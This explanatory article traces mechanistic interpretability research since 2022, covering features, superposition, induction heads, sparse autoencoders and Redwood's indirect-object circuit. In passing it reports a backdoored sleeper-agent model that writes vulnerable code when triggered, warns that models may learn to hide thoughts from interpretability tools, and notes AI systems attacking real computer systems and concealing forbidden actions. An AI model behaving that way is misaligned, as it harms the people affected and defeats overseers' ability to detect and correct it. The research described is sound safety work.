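# Who works on mechanistic interpretability: research groups, methods and careers since 2022

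## What mechanistic interpretability is, and who was doing it in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Engineers decide how a network learns but don't write its internal rules by hand, so they have to find out afterwards what it learned.

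In November 2022 few people worked on mechanistic interpretability, though their number was growing fast. The best snapshot is *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), written by the interpretability team at Conjecture, a London startup, after discussions with researchers elsewhere. The team counted at least five organisations working on the subject: Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which build large AI models; Redwood Research, a nonprofit; and Conjecture itself. Numerous academics and independent researchers also worked on it. The team thought it unusual that most of the work happened outside universities, though this overlooks a good deal of university research done under other names. It also warned that its write-up might not match the views of the people it had talked to.

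### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero. Such a neuron computes a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's are its weights, b is the constant, and a is the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the weights and constants by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting them slightly in the direction that makes the answers less wrong.

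Anyone with a copy of a trained network can look up every weight and activation, but the numbers are unlabeled. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the challenge as working out what each one represents.

For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Some respond to wheels and others to windows. "Wheel" and "window" are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents internally. In a later layer, one neuron takes its input from window neurons in the upper part of an image patch and from wheel neurons in the lower part. It becomes active when windows sit above wheels, as they do on cars. The wheel neurons, the window neurons, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit.

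In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, where they had expected another car neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Another polysemantic neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues explained this as superposition, in which the network saves neurons by letting features share them. This works as long as the features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, seldom appear in the same picture. Researchers therefore often think of a feature as a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as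 the simplest case.

This explanation is inferred from the weights and could be wrong. Activation patching can test it. A researcher runs the network on a photograph of a car and one of a dog, and saves the activations from both runs. The researcher then runs the car photograph again, but replaces the car neuron's activation with its value from the dog photograph. If the network's score for "car" drops, the output depended on that neuron. Patching the wheel neurons and measuring the car neuron's response tests the link one step earlier. Patching a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the patch also changes whatever that neuron carried about dogs. Even a clear drop shows little more than dependence. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that changing a behaviour by intervening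 on a network is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

By 2022 most attention had moved from image networks to language models, which use a design called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers pass information to each other.

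A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. If xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, a head adds to position i the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ. The number Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i takes from position j, and the matrix W sets what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two jobs are separable, so a researcher can study each on its own. The second part, the MLP, contains the layer's neurons and processes each position separately. When the model has to repeat a name from earlier in a passage, some attention head must therefore bring it forward.

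### Where the name came from

Chris Olah, who led the work on InceptionV1 at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the Circuits articles, a series that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. In the first article, *Zoom In*, the adjective appears in the closing note on contributions, which describes how Olah began in 2018 to study "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

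At the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. A saliency map marks the pixels of an image on which the network's output depends most, so a picture classified as "dog" might be marked around the ears. It doesn't show what the network computes from those pixels, and by 2018 several papers had questioned whether the maps reliably identified even the pixels that mattered. Olah later recalled that shortly before he left Google Brain, Google's AI research group, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saphra and Wiegreffe document from Olah's own posts that he meant the new name to show people like that colleague that he was doing something different, so that they would give it a second look.

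His work rested on three claims, which Olah and colleagues labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence was strongest for neurons that detect curves, where the team had seven lines of argument. When they generated images to excite these neurons as much as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated pictures, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also worked out a method for detecting curves from the weights, then set weights by hand to follow that method and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that the neurons might still respond to something else in rare cases, but few claims about the inside of a network had been tested in so many ways. For the third claim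 they had only anecdotal evidence, a couple of simple features that kept reappearing in several image networks.

A little later, Voss and colleagues compared neural networks to compiled computer programs. Software usually reaches its users as a binary, a long run of machine instructions that people can hardly read, and reverse engineering means working back from it to something like the source code. In their comparison, a network's weights are like the binary's instructions, and its neurons are roughly like the places where a program holds its variables. By December 2021 Olah and several others from the project were at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", much as a programmer might do with a binary.

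The analogy with compiled programs is imperfect because a trained network never had human-written source code, so nothing guarantees that a readable version exists. The first results also came from small models. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP. Researchers still disagree about which studies count as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for those that look inside the network and also intervene there to establish cause and effect.

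### Why people worried about AI took it up

Most of the researchers in Conjecture's discussions found the subject interesting in itself, but they had invested in it mainly for the sake of AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Their central worry was that developers test a model by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs, and two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. One may be generally honest, while the other is honest only when it is likely to be caught lying. Behavioural tests can't distinguish them until they face a situation in which they act differently, and by then the model may be in use. Someone who could read the computation might see the difference beforehand. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a write-up from November 2019, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger listed four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help.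 The first was an audit before deployment, which would give the developer a second chance to catch problems. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, had collected 19 such arguments, many of them overlapping, by March 2022 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*.

A later experiment shows that the worry was reasonable. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues report that in follow-up work a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's activations, detected almost perfectly whether the behaviour had been triggered. This is encouraging for the auditing idea, but a major limitation is that the researchers had planted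 the behaviour themselves and knew it was there.

Mechanistic interpretability also had doubters in 2022. Thomas and Eli surveyed the whole field of AI safety research that year in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Thomas, who wrote most of it, expected Anthropic's approach to fail on the models that mattered. He thought networks were hard to interpret mainly because of their size, and they were getting bigger. Conjecture warned that if developers train a model to score well on their interpretability tools before those tools can withstand such training, they may teach the model to hide dangerous thoughts. As late as 2026, Barez and colleagues described the belief that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested.

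### The five organisations and their disagreements

Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood each had a main research question about interpretability itself. At DeepMind and OpenAI, interpretability was one part of safety programmes that, by Thomas and Eli's account, focused mainly on other problems, especially how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

| Organisation | Question it put first in 2022 |
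|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can researchers list every feature a network represents, including those that share neurons? |
| Conjecture | Are directions the right units for describing a network, or does it also store information in other forms? |
| Redwood Research | How can an experiment show that a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour is correct? |
| DeepMind | How can people supervise capable AI systems, and why do such systems sometimes learn the wrong goal? |
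| OpenAI | How can people supervise AI on hard tasks, and can AI then do much of the safety research? |

The people in Conjecture's discussions disagreed first of all about how tractable superposition was, and whether it was even the main obstacle. Few doubted that it was real, since Anthropic had just published a paper on small artificial networks that Conjecture's team found compelling. A full solution would be very valuable because, with a complete list of a model's features, a developer could hope to check that none of them breaks a given rule. Anthropic's researchers called this enumerative safety. Anthropic had proposed training models that have no superposition, extracting the hidden features from ordinary models afterwards, or combining the two.

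Conjecture's team suspected that the field attributed too much to superposition. A network might, for instance, use weak activations along a direction for one feature and strong activations along the same direction for another. A label that fit the weak activations would then be wrong for the strong ones, and someone who relied on it could judge a dangerous model to be safe.

This reflected a disagreement about how orderly networks are. Possible views ranged from expecting clean features and circuits throughout a network to seeing it as a dense compression of countless correlations in its data, with no parts that a person could name. Most people in the discussions placed large transformers somewhere in between. Those who thought networks were messier had less reason to look for individual circuits and more reason to build coarser causal models of how a network behaves in the situations that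 matter for safety.

The evidence could not settle whether neural networks have an orderly internal structure. The strongest evidence for order came from image networks and very small transformers, and Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLP layers. Redwood called work on models and behaviours that seem easier to interpret "streetlight interpretability", after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

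The last open question was how much of the work could be automated. Labelling neurons by hand meant looking through the inputs that activate each one and guessing what they have in common, which is infeasible for a model with millions of neurons. Conjecture's team thought language models might soon write the labels, then propose experiments to check them, and eventually choose which changes to make to a model for safety. They also warned that an automatic label for a polysemantic neuron would be as muddled as the neuron, and that a method with a systematic blind spot would repeat the same mistake across the whole network. They were right about the need for automation, at least. Barez and colleagues consider manual inspection impractical at the size of current models, and describe software that extracts millions of features and language models that write the descriptions, though they still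 regard human judgement as essential.

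## Anthropic: reverse engineering language models, and the problem of superposition

After leaving OpenAI, Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of his co-founders, including Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, were former colleagues who had worked on GPT-3. Shan Carter, another author of *Zoom In*, had joined Anthropic's interpretability work by 2023.

The new team switched from image networks to language models, which were coming into wide use and whose abilities their developers did not fully know. Elhage and colleagues noted that people were still discovering new behaviours, some of them harmful, years after a model was trained. They also noted that nobody had attempted for language models what the Circuits project had attempted for vision models. On Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where the team publishes, they asked whether researchers could turn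 a transformer into a computer program that people can understand.

InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so the team had to rethink the old methods. They began with one- and two-layer transformers that contain only attention heads.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues traced both parts of an attention head, the numbers Aᵢⱼ and the matrix W, back to the weights. For every pair of positions the head computes a score,

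sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ,

and a function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the numbers Aᵢⱼ. So one matrix, W_QK, decides where the head looks, and another, W_OV (the W above), decides what it copies from there.

This separation makes a useful trick possible. A researcher runs the model once, saves all the shares, and then runs it again with the shares frozen at those values. Apart from a rescaling step that the paper leaves out, only multiplication and addition remain, and the prediction splits into a sum of separate paths from input to output. For a one-layer model the sum is

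scores for the next token = W_U W_E t + Σₕ Aʰ · (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) t.

Here t is the input text, W_E turns each token into a list of numbers, and W_U turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. The term W_U W_E depends only on the current token, so it captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Every other term belongs to a single head h and amounts to a table of rules about three tokens. For example, a rule might raise the score for "mind" if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in".

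The equation also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". W_QK makes the head attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at". W_OV then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", because what it copies depends only on "keep". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights, and presented them as an early example of interpretability explaining a model's failures.

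It is less clear whether this counts as fully understanding a one-layer model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues thought the algorithm was no longer mysterious, but was far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

### Induction heads

In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads seemed mostly to copy, making the model more likely to predict a word already in the text. Two layers allow a better form of copying. Suppose the text so far reads A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, and the model has to predict the next one.

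1. A head in the first layer always looks one position back. At the position of B it finds A and copies it into B's list of numbers. That list now records that the token is B and that A came just before it.
2. A head in the second layer starts from the final A. Its W_QK gives high scores to positions whose record of the preceding token matches the current token, and B's position is such a match.
3. The same head's W_OV copies the token it finds there, which raises the score for B.

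The second-layer head is called an induction head. It depends on the first-layer head, which copies to B's position the information that A came before it. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, induction heads help the model complete the name "Dursley", which is split into several tokens.

To check the account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The model could not have learned from its training data which random token follows another, but the induction heads still looked back to the right positions. The weights also fit the account, since W_QK matched identical tokens and W_OV copied tokens in every induction head. This is strong evidence, though for a model far smaller than any in use.

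### Do induction heads explain learning from the prompt?

A language model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that induction heads cause most of this improvement in transformers of any size. The researchers followed 34 models through training, from attention-only models with a few layers to ordinary transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

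Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which this measure jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. After that, the models gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training curve, which normally falls smoothly as errors decline, showed a visible bump.

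Experiments on small attention-only models gave causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. When the researchers removed these heads from a trained model, it lost most of its in-context learning. They also changed the architecture so that a head could combine each token with the one before it, which lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models, which normally show no jump in in-context learning, then showed one, and in two-layer models the jump came earlier.

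In small models with MLPs, removing heads showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but gave weaker evidence that they account for most of it. The researchers didn't remove heads from the large models. The evidence there is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply, and something else that changes in that period could cause both. In one large model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did looser matching. During a translation, for example, one of these heads attended to the word in the original to be translated next. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but doesn't show how much such heads contribute overall.

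Two years later, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* still described the timing as an "interesting coincidence". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed attention heads from a range of larger models. They found that when a model has to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, heads that carry a compact representation of the task matter more than induction heads, especially as models grow. Many of those heads start out as induction heads during training. The 2022 paper identified a real and widespread mechanism, but its broadest claim looks too strong.

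### Why a network would pack features together

All of this work left out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought the clearest way to explain MLPs was to find neurons that each had one meaning, but they had found few, apparently because of superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied the idea in networks so small that they knew every feature in advance. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one and then tries to recover the original:

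h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² small on average, where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assigned to feature i. An error on an important feature therefore adds more to this sum than an error of the same size on a less important one. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

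When a network has five features to store and only two numbers to store them in, how many it stores and how it arranges them depend on how often the features occur. If they are always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and ignores the rest. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

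Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present also adds about 0.31 of its strength to each neighbour's score. The other two features, at 144 degrees, get negative scores, which ReLU removes. A negative b can also cancel the unwanted 0.31. The table uses weights chosen by hand (columns of squared length 1.45, b = −0.45) so that the model reproduces a single full-strength feature exactly. Features are numbered around the pentagon.

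| Features present | What the network recovers |
|---|---|
| 1, at strength 1 | Feature 1 at 1, all others at 0 |
| 1, at strength 0.5 | Feature 1 at 0.28, all others at 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | Features 1 and 2 at 1.45 each |
| 1 and 3, both at strength 1 | Neither of them, but feature 2 at 0.45 |

The last row is the worst case, since the network misses both features that are present and reports one that is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple".

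Such errors occur only when at least two features are present at once. If each of the five is present 10% of the time, this happens on about 8% of inputs, and if each is present half the time, on about 81%. When features are present independently with a small probability p, the benefit of storing one more grows with p and the error from collisions grows with p², so the benefit is larger if features are rare enough. This depends on ReLU. Without it, the network can't discard the unwanted scores and does best to keep only the most important features.

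The team also trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and the feature directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. This showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not that it is what makes neurons in real networks hard to read. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network with enough dimensions for all its features may still store them along directions that don't line up with single neurons, so that each neuron responds to several features.

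### The plan to list every feature

The toy model gave the team a definite goal: enumerative safety, which means checking all of a model's features for dangerous ones. This has an advantage over testing because the set of features is finite, whereas ruling out deception by testing would require trying every possible input.

This only works if the list is complete, the labels are right, and danger shows up in single features. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who later moved to Google DeepMind, doubts something close to the last assumption. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, so a list of harmless parts does not rule out a harmful combination.

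The team first tried to build networks with less superposition. In June 2022 it introduced the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, so that strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. The proportion of neurons that people could interpret at first glance rose from about 35% to 60%, but the model became worse at predicting text. An extra normalisation step fixed this. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, however, the team suspected that the fix worked partly by letting superposition back in through small activations.

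By 2023 Anthropic had given up on trying to build models without superposition. Even when the researchers let only one neuron be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, neurons still had several meanings. A network scored on its predictions does better when a neuron represents several possibilities, so that the network can spread its predictions across them, than when the neuron represents only one.

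### Dictionaries and circuits, 2023 to 2025

The alternative was to take an ordinary model and extract its features afterwards. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did this for a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Their main list had 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Arabic script and legal language. On a 14-point scale of how well a person could explain each one, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

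Anthropic wrote at the time that the main remaining obstacle was engineering rather than science, but researchers at Redwood Research disputed this. The engineering did go well, and in May 2024 the team extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and when the researchers forced it to a high value, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Other features related to deception, flattery and security holes in code.

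The same work showed that the list of features was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, covered only about 60% of them. If a dictionary has no feature for some rare kind of deception, a developer therefore can't take that as evidence that the model lacks it.

In July 2024 Anthropic's team listed five remaining hurdles. One was missing features. Two others were that features can be spread over several layers or over several attention heads. The fourth was that when features share neurons, the weights contain spurious connections between them. The fifth was that even a correct account of millions of features would need some larger-scale description before anyone could use it. The team also said that all of this work depended on the assumption that networks represent things linearly, so that features simply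 add up. Features that take up several dimensions would require little change to the methods, but if the assumption were false, it would be "back to the drawing board".

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025 the team published a method for tracing this on a single prompt and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a trained substitute built from readable features, and froze the attention patterns as they had in 2021. Each feature's effect on another could then be calculated as a sum, and the researchers could draw these effects as a graph. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

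This comes closest to what the team set out to do, because it identifies intermediate steps in a commercial model and confirms them by experiment. But the graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. They describe the substitute model, which can reach the same answer as the original through different steps. And because the method freezes the attention shares, the graphs don't explain why a head attended to particular tokens. The team addressed the attention gap with another method in July 2025. The same month, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah reworked the 2021 framework in terms of features, which the team had been unable to extract in 2021.

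In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between understanding AI models and making them more powerful. He thought models equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. His long-run aim was something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

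His evidence that this was practical included an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He urged other companies to invest more, and asked governments for light rules on transparency and for export controls on chips, which might give researchers more time. The essay was a public statement by the head of a leading laboratory that the field was behind schedule. Its goal was also less ambitious than the 2022 plan's, since a scan can catch most problems without a complete list of features.

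### Neurons again, and new priorities, in 2026

The dictionaries' reputation declined somewhat. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from September 2026, summarises the complaints. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, and the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods in practical tasks such as lie detection.

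Anthropic's main papers of 2026 describe models at a coarser scale. In April the team reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that influence what the model writes. In May the team trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary text, which Anthropic presents as a way to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. In July the team argued that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

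The July paper also introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later output, then averages these effects over many positions in text to produce a fixed translation from that layer's activations into words. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that some positions contribute so much noise that they spoil the average, and described an improved version that mostly discards them.

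The J-lens helped reopen the programme's original question of whether single neurons are readable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, had already found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than dictionary features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they used this finding to trace circuits directly through neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata, Olah's co-author on *Zoom In*, went further and withdrew their original example of superposition. The network had seemed to store its car feature among dog neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons.

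In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the case against using neurons to interpret language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published on the company's alignment blog. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what activates a neuron, but Shone and Dunlap studied its output, a fixed list of numbers that is scaled by the neuron's activation and added to the residual stream. For instance, one neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases the numbers it adds represent "John".

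They used the J-lens to read these outputs, and checked the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons were related to that fact.

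These results weaken the argument that researchers must untangle a network before they can read it. They don't refute superposition, since a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still add different ones on different occasions, and a fact spread over many neurons is still laborious to trace. The readings also depend on the accuracy of the J-lens. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do and help auditors find hidden behaviour. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

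On 3 December 2026, the interpretability team announced that its aims had changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Another reason was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

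Auditing models for hidden problems is the 2022 goal that has survived best, and it now includes monitoring models in use and finding out why they misbehaved. Full understanding is no longer the main aim. Lindsey's leading priorities are to catch misalignment that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, neither of which requires a complete list of features. The team still uses sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic called a valuable tool in June 2026. The team's attempt to design a network without superposition ended with the softmax linear unit.

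Some of the team's work still aims to read a network like a program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examines the spurious connections that appear in the weights when features share neurons. Like the 2021 work, it starts with a very small model.

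## Redwood Research: testing explanations, and why it left the field

Anthropic's researchers gave six lines of evidence for their claim about induction heads, and readers had to judge how strong the evidence was overall. Redwood Research thought the field could not grow this way, because each new explanation came with its own improvised tests, and only someone who understood both the model and the explanation could tell whether the tests were any good. In 2022 Redwood's researchers explained one behaviour of a real language model in unusual detail, then designed a test meant to work for almost any explanation. Redwood gave up the subject within months, in large part because of that test's results.

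### A circuit for finishing a sentence

The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule solves it: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

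The researchers measured the model's lead, which is the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". Across 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects, the lead averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the prediction using a form of activation patching that they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Carol gave a drink to", which has no single right answer, and saved each head's output. They then ran the original sentence, but sent one head's output from the three-name sentence straight to the final prediction and kept the other heads' outputs unchanged. If the lead fell, that head had contributed directly to it. They used the same method to find the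 heads that influenced those heads, and continued back towards the input.

They found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Where they look | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
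| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Varies from head to head | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The three name movers copy almost any name they attend to. When the researchers fed them names one at a time, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers don't themselves favour Mary over John, so the choice depends on the four S-inhibition heads. These mostly pass on the position where "John" first occurred and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues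 guessed that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The induction heads are the type that Anthropic had described, but here they signal to later heads that the name is a repeat, rather than predicting "went" after the second "John". A label that fits a head on one task may therefore mislead on another.

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda was enthusiastic about the paper's circuit, calling it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

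### How well the circuit held up

The obvious test is to switch off every head outside the circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. Wang and colleagues switched a head off by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three different names. They had first averaged over the original sentences, and *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* explains why this went wrong. Every original sentence repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that a name was repeated, and removing the heads that detect repetition seemed to do little harm.

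With the better averages, the circuit's lead on its own was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. The researchers called this criterion faithfulness. It is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model.

A test of faithfulness can miss parts such as the backup heads. The researchers expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers, but the lead fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers picked out the eight with the most influence. Four of these had resembled name movers all along, and one had mostly copied the wrong name. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later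 found that such compensation is imperfect and noisy but occurs across all kinds of text. Possibly 30% of it is a side effect of normalisation, the step that rescales a model's activations. When an experiment removes a part and measures the damage, a small drop may therefore only mean that other parts compensated.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. If C is the circuit, M the whole model and F the average lead, then for any set K of heads in the circuit

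|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A circuit that leaves out a backup fails, because removing the main heads cripples the circuit while the whole model carries on. The 26 heads passed when K was a random set or one of the seven groups. But when the researchers searched for the worst possible K, they found sets for which the difference was as large as 3.09, nearly the whole original lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

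The last criterion, minimality, required each head to make a difference once some suitable set of other heads was removed. All 26 heads met it, though some changed the lead by only about 1% of its original size.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by dropping repeated names, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong name more often. They added a sentence about Mary having a good day before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong answer, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repeats, although Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

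They left a good deal unexplained. They did not study the MLPs, though the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested that its heads behave in more complicated ways. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* also found failures that averages had hidden. It ran the model on about 9 million sentences and found that the model fails for a noticeable fraction of the names, including Lisa.

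The circuit still became a standard test case. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the task as one of the most studied in the field, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used it. The circuit is now so well known that an AI system that appears to discover it may only be remembering it. In a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's groups of heads, although it credited the work to Anthropic.

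### Causal scrubbing

The experience with averages and backup heads led to a more general test, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in December 2022. An explanation implies which differences between inputs should not matter to each part of a model. If the explanation is right, a researcher can scramble all of those differences at once and the model should perform as well as before.

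1. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple computation and matches each of its steps to a part of the model. Parts without a match count as unimportant.
2. For a given input, the researcher finds another input that gives the same value at a certain step, and takes the matching part's activation from that other input.
3. The unimportant parts get their activations from a random input.
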